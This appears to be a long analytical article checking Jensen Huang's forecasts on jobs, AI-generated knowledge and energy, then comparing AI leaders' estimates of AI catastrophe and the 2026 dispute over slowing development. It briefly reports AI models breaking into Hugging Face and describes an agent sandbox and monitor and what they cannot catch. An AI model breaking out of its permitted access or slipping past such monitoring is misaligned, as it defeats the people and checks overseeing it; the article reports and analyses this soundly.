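French data look similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It also found that fewer contracts ended and that firms using AI heavily had about the same total employment as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects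 on Employment* (2026) argues that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect, partly because few firms have seriously adopted it. In the United States, Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) also suggests that the effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Layoff counts leave out people who never get a first job, so a story about jobs that survive, like the one about radiologists, can easily miss this kind of harm.

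Call center workers are closer to Huang's vegetable choppers, since answering routine questions is most of their job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell from a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines in records going back to 2009. Yet the drop is modest for an occupation so exposed to AI, and employment hasn't fallen everywhere. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centers and other office services, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

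Huang's general claim has therefore held up for total employment and for experienced workers, but he offered little to people looking for their first job. The jobs he predicted in repairing robots and making clothes for them can't help these people yet, because he told Rogan that the robots were still a few years away.

### Ninety percent of the world's knowledge

Huang predicted that in two or three years "90% of the world's knowledge will likely be generated by AI", as quoted in Rude Vulture's *CEO of Nvidia*. That sets a deadline between December 2027 and December 2028, but it is unclear what unit of knowledge the 90% refers to.

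If Huang meant that AI would produce 90 percent of everything humanity knows, it would have to produce nine times as much knowledge as all the people who ever lived. If he meant 90 percent of the new knowledge in a given year, AI would have to produce nine times as much as people do that year. That is far easier, but someone would still have to decide how to count knowledge. Counting words would heavily favor AI, since a model can rewrite the same encyclopedia entry ten thousand times, while counting discoveries would exclude all those versions. It is also unclear how to credit shared work, such as a chemist's experiment that an AI model planned and wrote up.

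Huang's explanation suggests that he was thinking of volume. He saw little difference between learning from AI and learning from a textbook by strangers, because the reader has to check the facts either way. In wallstreetcn's transcript he also says that some of the knowledge in a computer is true and some is false, though most philosophers would say that a false statement isn't knowledge. The forecast could well come true under so loose a definition, and may have already. It is much bolder if knowledge includes only new findings that somebody has checked. People looking at the same evidence in 2028 could therefore reasonably disagree about whether he was right.

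He made a similar but narrower prediction in 2026. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he says that much of the data for training future models will probably be synthetic, or generated by computers. A developer could measure that share, but it would be weak evidence about the world's knowledge as a whole.

### Energy

Huang agreed with Rogan that energy was the bottleneck for AI. He gave President Trump much of the credit for easing it, saying that the administration's support for energy growth had saved the AI industry and that nobody could build AI data centers or chip factories without that support. It is hard to know what would have happened under another president, but companies were building large data centers well before Trump returned to office in January 2025. More fuel also doesn't solve the whole problem. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, complained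 about a "bureaucratic and complex electricity grid" that could slow AI down, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*.

Huang nevertheless expected the energy that AI uses to be negligible for most people in ten years. He said that computing performance had improved 100,000-fold in the previous ten, and that a car that had improved as much would hardly need any fuel. A 100,000-fold gain over a decade is a factor of about 3.2 every year. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give only a 32-fold gain over the same period.

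The comparison treats performance as if it were efficiency. Some of Nvidia's gains came from joining more chips together, which uses more power. But even if efficiency did improve 100,000-fold, total energy use would depend on two other things as well:

total energy = number of tasks × computation per task × energy per computation

If people and AI agents gave AI a thousand times as many tasks as today, and each task took a thousand times as much computation because the models think for longer, total computation would grow a millionfold. Even if each unit of computation needed 100,000 times less energy, AI would still use ten times as much energy as it does now. These numbers are invented, but Huang looked forward to hundreds of millions of agents and to models that use a thousandfold improvement to reflect more. Ticong also reported that he said each new generation of AI systems needs far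 more energy than the last.

Both of Huang's claims can be true if they concern different AI. He told Rogan that most people and most countries won't need the newest models, because "yesterday's AI" will be very good and will run on a phone. Running a 2025 model may well take a trivial amount of energy in 2035, but the companies competing to build the best model of 2035 will still want all the electricity they can get. Huang came close to saying this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he called Nvidia's computers very energy efficient but said they "in aggregate still consume a lot of power". He also said that Moore's law had largely slowed, so future gains have to come from redesigning whole systems, and another factor of 100,000 is far from certain.

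Data centers' total electricity use has been rising. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that the world's data centers, for AI and all other purposes, had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity use. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. American households were already paying more for power when Huang spoke, although data centers are only one possible cause. Asianet Newsable reported that prices in September 2025 were 7.4% higher than a year earlier.

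Huang's answer to the shortage was nuclear power. "I think you're going to see a whole bunch of small nuclear reactors," he said, putting this six or seven years away, in late 2031 or 2032. Technology companies would run these reactors, of a few hundred megawatts each, for their own use and sell any surplus to the grid. Wright said that three small reactors would "go critical" by July 4, 2026. A reactor goes critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which can happen long before it supplies a customer.

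Google's parent company, Alphabet, has ordered 500 megawatts from the reactor developer Kairos Power, with the first unit planned for 2030, according to CoinCentral's *Why Nvidia's Jensen Huang Thinks AI's Future Depends on Nuclear Power*. If that unit arrives on time, the rest of the "whole bunch" of reactors Huang predicted will have a year or two to follow. Running without a break, 500 megawatts would produce about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. Huang may be right that the reactors will arrive by 2032, but it would take more than a hundred orders of that size to cover the growth in electricity demand that the International Energy Agency projected between 2024 and 2030.

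## How does Huang's view compare with other leaders' estimates, and how was it answered?

Huang did not give Rogan a numerical estimate, but several people who build, fund or study AI have given one, or at least a judgment. A dash means the speaker gave no time period.

| Speaker | Date | Wording | Outcome meant | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | December 2025 | "extremely unlikely" | humans losing control to AI | – |
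| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | "0% chance" | the end of the world | by 2030 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025 | 20% | human "annihilation" | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | – |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023 | reducing the risk "should be a global priority" | extinction | – |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | "actually pretty high" | "p(doom) scenarios" | – |
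| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20%, a "wild guess" | extinction or societal collapse (reports differ) | – |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | AI killing all humans | ten years |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | November 2026 | "high risk" | AI takeover | three years |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2024 | not "in the ballpark" | existential risks | work of the next year |
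| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | October 2024 | "complete B.S." | AI threatening humanity | – |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | June 2023 | "a profound category error" | AI deciding to kill humanity | – |
| AI researchers (1,321 answers) | 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | – |

### Why the numbers don't form a ranking

Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% are estimates of different things. Musk was talking about annihilation, according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that Amodei, speaking at an Axios conference, split the future into two outcomes, with a 75% chance of things going really well and a 25% chance of them going really badly. He could therefore think extinction much less likely than Musk does and still give the higher number.

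Reporters also attach the same estimate to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Two weeks later, Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, also for Axios, gave it as the chance of societal collapse.

Some estimates do have a fixed order. Extinction is one kind of AI catastrophe, and 2030 comes before 2036, so a consistent person must accept that:

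P(extinction by 2030) ≤ P(extinction by 2036) ≤ P(any AI catastrophe, ever)

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave "over 10%" for roughly the middle term. He may well be more pessimistic than Musk, whose estimate is twice as high but has no deadline. Huang's "0%" is for the first and smallest of the three terms, so someone could agree with him about 2030 and with Hubinger about the decade. Deadlines are also easy to misreport. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's phrase about the next decade and a few lines later changes it to "by 2030".

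Other estimates depend on a condition. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", as Axios quotes him. Leaving aside takeovers by weaker systems, the unconditional chance is a product:

chance of takeover = chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance of losing control of it once it exists

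Suppose two people both think catastrophe is 50% likely if superintelligence arrives. If one thinks superintelligence is 80% likely in the period and the other 10%, their overall estimates are 40% and 5%. Christiano has since described the risk without that condition. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he told the Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

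According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was high, but that he was optimistic because people are more likely to rally against the risk as it rises. On that view, a frightening estimate can turn out too high because it prompts people to reduce the risk.

Most of the skeptics gave no number. Andreessen argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is not alive and so doesn't want to kill anyone, which resembles Huang's argument from consciousness. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave his blunt verdict to the Wall Street Journal. Zuckerberg's remark, taken from a compilation by Obsolete, covered only what Meta and its rivals would be working on over the following year, a period that ended in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that the leadership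 of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, does not discuss extreme risks, but this is not evidence that it considers them small.

Nobody calculated any of these figures from data. Hinton told CNN that there isn't enough evidence for precise probabilities. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number when a question has too many parts to keep track of. Axios noted that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The numbers are still somewhat informative, since a person who says 10% evidently thinks the danger deserves serious effort, but the difference between Hinton's 20% and Amodei's 25% means almost nothing.

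### Surveys of researchers

In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction risk, using several wordings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the wording in the table, which covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents were divided. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so the lower half averaged at most 5% and the upper half at least 27%. Huang's "extremely unlikely" therefore looks less unusual beside the researchers' estimates than beside those of the heads of frontier labs, although 5% is still well above what most people mean by those words.

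Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking the question in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The survey's leader says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misconceptions lead people to underrate its methods. The choice of respondents also matters. The organizers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a slightly different question before the event, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. That audience had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

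O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and included an open question about what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main answer, the team reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the other survey, because someone can put extinction at 5% and worry more about a harm that seems nearly certain. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks. However, they answered in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models.

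Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, though a person could favor that because of a 2% risk or a 50% one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports probabilities collected in May and June 2026, but for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave 70%. Huang could accept both figures, since he told Rogan that some cyberattacks would always succeed.

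### Few people answered the episode itself

Many outlets covered the Rogan interview, but most only repeated the quotation, often in its spliced form. Few named experts publicly criticized or defended what Huang had said about losing control. Stephen Witt's description of Huang as a believer in zero risk comes from his biography of Huang and was not a response to the interview. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticized Huang in April 2026 for his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, not the one with Rogan.

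The lack of response is not very surprising, because the exchange was brief and contained no figure to dispute. People did respond to Huang's later statements, which were harsher and came while the industry was arguing about whether to slow down.

### Huang's statements in 2026

In January 2026, shortly before the CES trade show, Huang appeared on the podcast No Priors. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and gloom to stop* describes an interview that covered jobs, robots and regulation as well as AI doom. Klotz's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports that Huang dismissed an all-powerful "god AI" as a myth and called the "doomer narrative" "extremely hurtful". He had argued to Rogan mainly that people would keep control of very capable AI, and now he also doubted that the most extreme kind would exist.

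With the second remark, Huang began arguing that the warnings themselves do damage, and he continued to argue this all year. In May he said that some chief executives had a "God complex" and that their apocalyptic talk could cause shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). In September he told the journalist Ezra Klein that fear of AI might keep young people from going to college. He may be right about that, but a harmful warning can still be correct. The harm is a reason to check a prediction carefully before repeating it.

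In July Huang told Axios that it was "complete nonsense" to say AI would end humanity. He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and to keep "science fiction" out of policy, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. Hong reports that at a G20 event in early September he asked governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. That rule fails for a permanent loss of control, as his cybersecurity argument does, because nobody could act until it had happened.

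The debate then intensified when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger gave his estimate while supporting Coxon. On September 12, Amodei published an essay proposing that the industry slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed it.

Two days later, Huang was being interviewed at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Trump called. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*).

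Away from the call, Huang was more careful. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that any AI developer that felt "out of control" should slow down or pause (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He still called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science".

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, wrongly dates Huang's remark about pausing to August and contrasts it with what he told CBS "weeks" later. Dina connects the remark to Trump's call, which Scribner and The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) both date to September 14. CBS released its first excerpt by September 18, so the two statements are about four days apart.

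On CBS, Huang said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Dina sees a hardening, and Huang's tone did harden, but his estimate may not have changed, because he denied a different claim each time. With Rogan he was talking about losing control, in July about the end of humanity with no deadline, and on CBS about the end of the world within a little over three years. The CBS denial has the most extreme wording of the three, although it covers the narrowest claim.

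Huang told Klein that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science", and that a prediction doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it. Hinton, who called his figure a "wild guess", would largely agree. But the same objection applies to Huang, because evidence too thin to support 10% is also too thin to support zero over any long period. His case is better for 2030 because the period is short, but he gave CBS an assurance and no calculation. He also told Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Failed forecasts are a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but nobody would survive to add a correct forecast of extinction to the record.

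### The dispute with Amodei over pacing

On September 15, the day after Trump's call, Amodei and Huang each spoke to Salesforce head Marc Benioff during the same keynote at the company's Dreamforce conference. Amodei compared AI to the car industry, saying that when one carmaker has an accident, perhaps with its brakes, even a company that believes it has the best safety record should check its own cars. Later in the keynote, Huang said, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Huang had also used cars as an example with Rogan, but to argue that a technology becomes safer as it becomes more powerful.

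The leaders disagree more about who decides on safety than about whether it matters. According to Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, Amodei wants the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work can catch up, with independent evaluators, common standards and international cooperation. Altman has also called for regulation, and for an agreement between the United States and China, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem for each company, under existing law, and told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should."

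Almost nobody could object to that sentence, because the dispute is about how fast "we should" go. Dina considers the All-In remark close to what the pacing proposals ask for, but Huang would leave each company to judge whether it is out of control and then to slow down alone. A company that slowed down would fall behind rivals that had judged themselves more generously, and the world would be little safer if those rivals were wrong. That is the main argument for a common pace. But a common pace would also hold back companies that had their systems under control, and somebody would have to enforce it in China as well as in the United States. Huang thinks the alarm has created a false choice between speed and safety.

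### Nvidia's safety software and the White House lunch

On September 28 Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform, the software that one of its executives said could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. One layer, OpenShell, runs an AI agent in an isolated environment and limits the files, tools, networks and passwords it can reach. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate Nvidia processor, and the company says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross the boundary. The separation is sensible because an agent that gains control of one machine does not automatically control the one monitoring it. The design also does not depend on the agent having particular goals.

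It can't help when an agent does harm with access it legitimately has, such as an email account it needs for its work. The executive's claim about the breach also depended on the lab having used the platform early, while evaluating its models. Hong quotes Huang as saying in the announcement that AI would fulfill its potential only "if we solve AI safety", so Huang evidently considers the problem unsolved.

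The next day Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House. Huang and others there questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. Stan (2026) relays this account from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of AI safety principles that Zuckerberg had drafted and Huang had helped persuade the labs to support. Huang was also leading a campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", which Trump made the executive branch's preferred term. Used this way, the term also covers existing AI.

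### Who gains from which story

Nvidia would lose money if AI development slowed. Its shares fell 3.4% on September 14, as investors worried that the calls for a slowdown would reduce spending. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'* asked whether Huang was right or "just talking his book", and a reader commenting on Klotz's article made the same point by quoting Huang's old sales line, "the more you buy the more you save". But Nvidia could also benefit if people took the risks seriously, because, as Hong points out, defending against rogue agents would also take chips.

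Huang makes a similar charge against the labs, some of which are his customers. He told Axios in July that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", and told CBS that those spreading fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what they were. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. He also said that the labs wanted relief from existing laws. He may have meant antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and could hinder a joint slowdown. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, so some people took Hubinger's post for advertising.

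Earlier in 2025, before the podcast, Amodei had called Huang's description of his motives an "outrageous lie", as Fortune (2025) reported. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton has no AI company to promote. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, years before OpenAI had a product to sell.

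Huang's own conduct shows that a motive for raising a problem proves little about whether the problem is real. On September 10 he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Eighteen days later Nvidia launched its own security product. OpenAI's models really had broken into Hugging Face, so the launch doesn't show that Nvidia had invented the problem of rogue agents.

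A motive does affect how much anyone can learn from a statement. One way to measure this is a ratio:

weight of a statement = chance that the speaker would say it if it were true ÷ chance that the speaker would say it if it were false

If Huang would call a takeover unlikely whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his saying so is not evidence for or against a takeover. A lab's warning of disaster is equally uninformative if the lab would have issued it whatever it believed. Statements against the speaker's own interest carry more weight, and each side has made some. Amodei has proposed slowing down his own company's main business, and Huang has told the companies that buy his chips to pause if they feel they have lost control.
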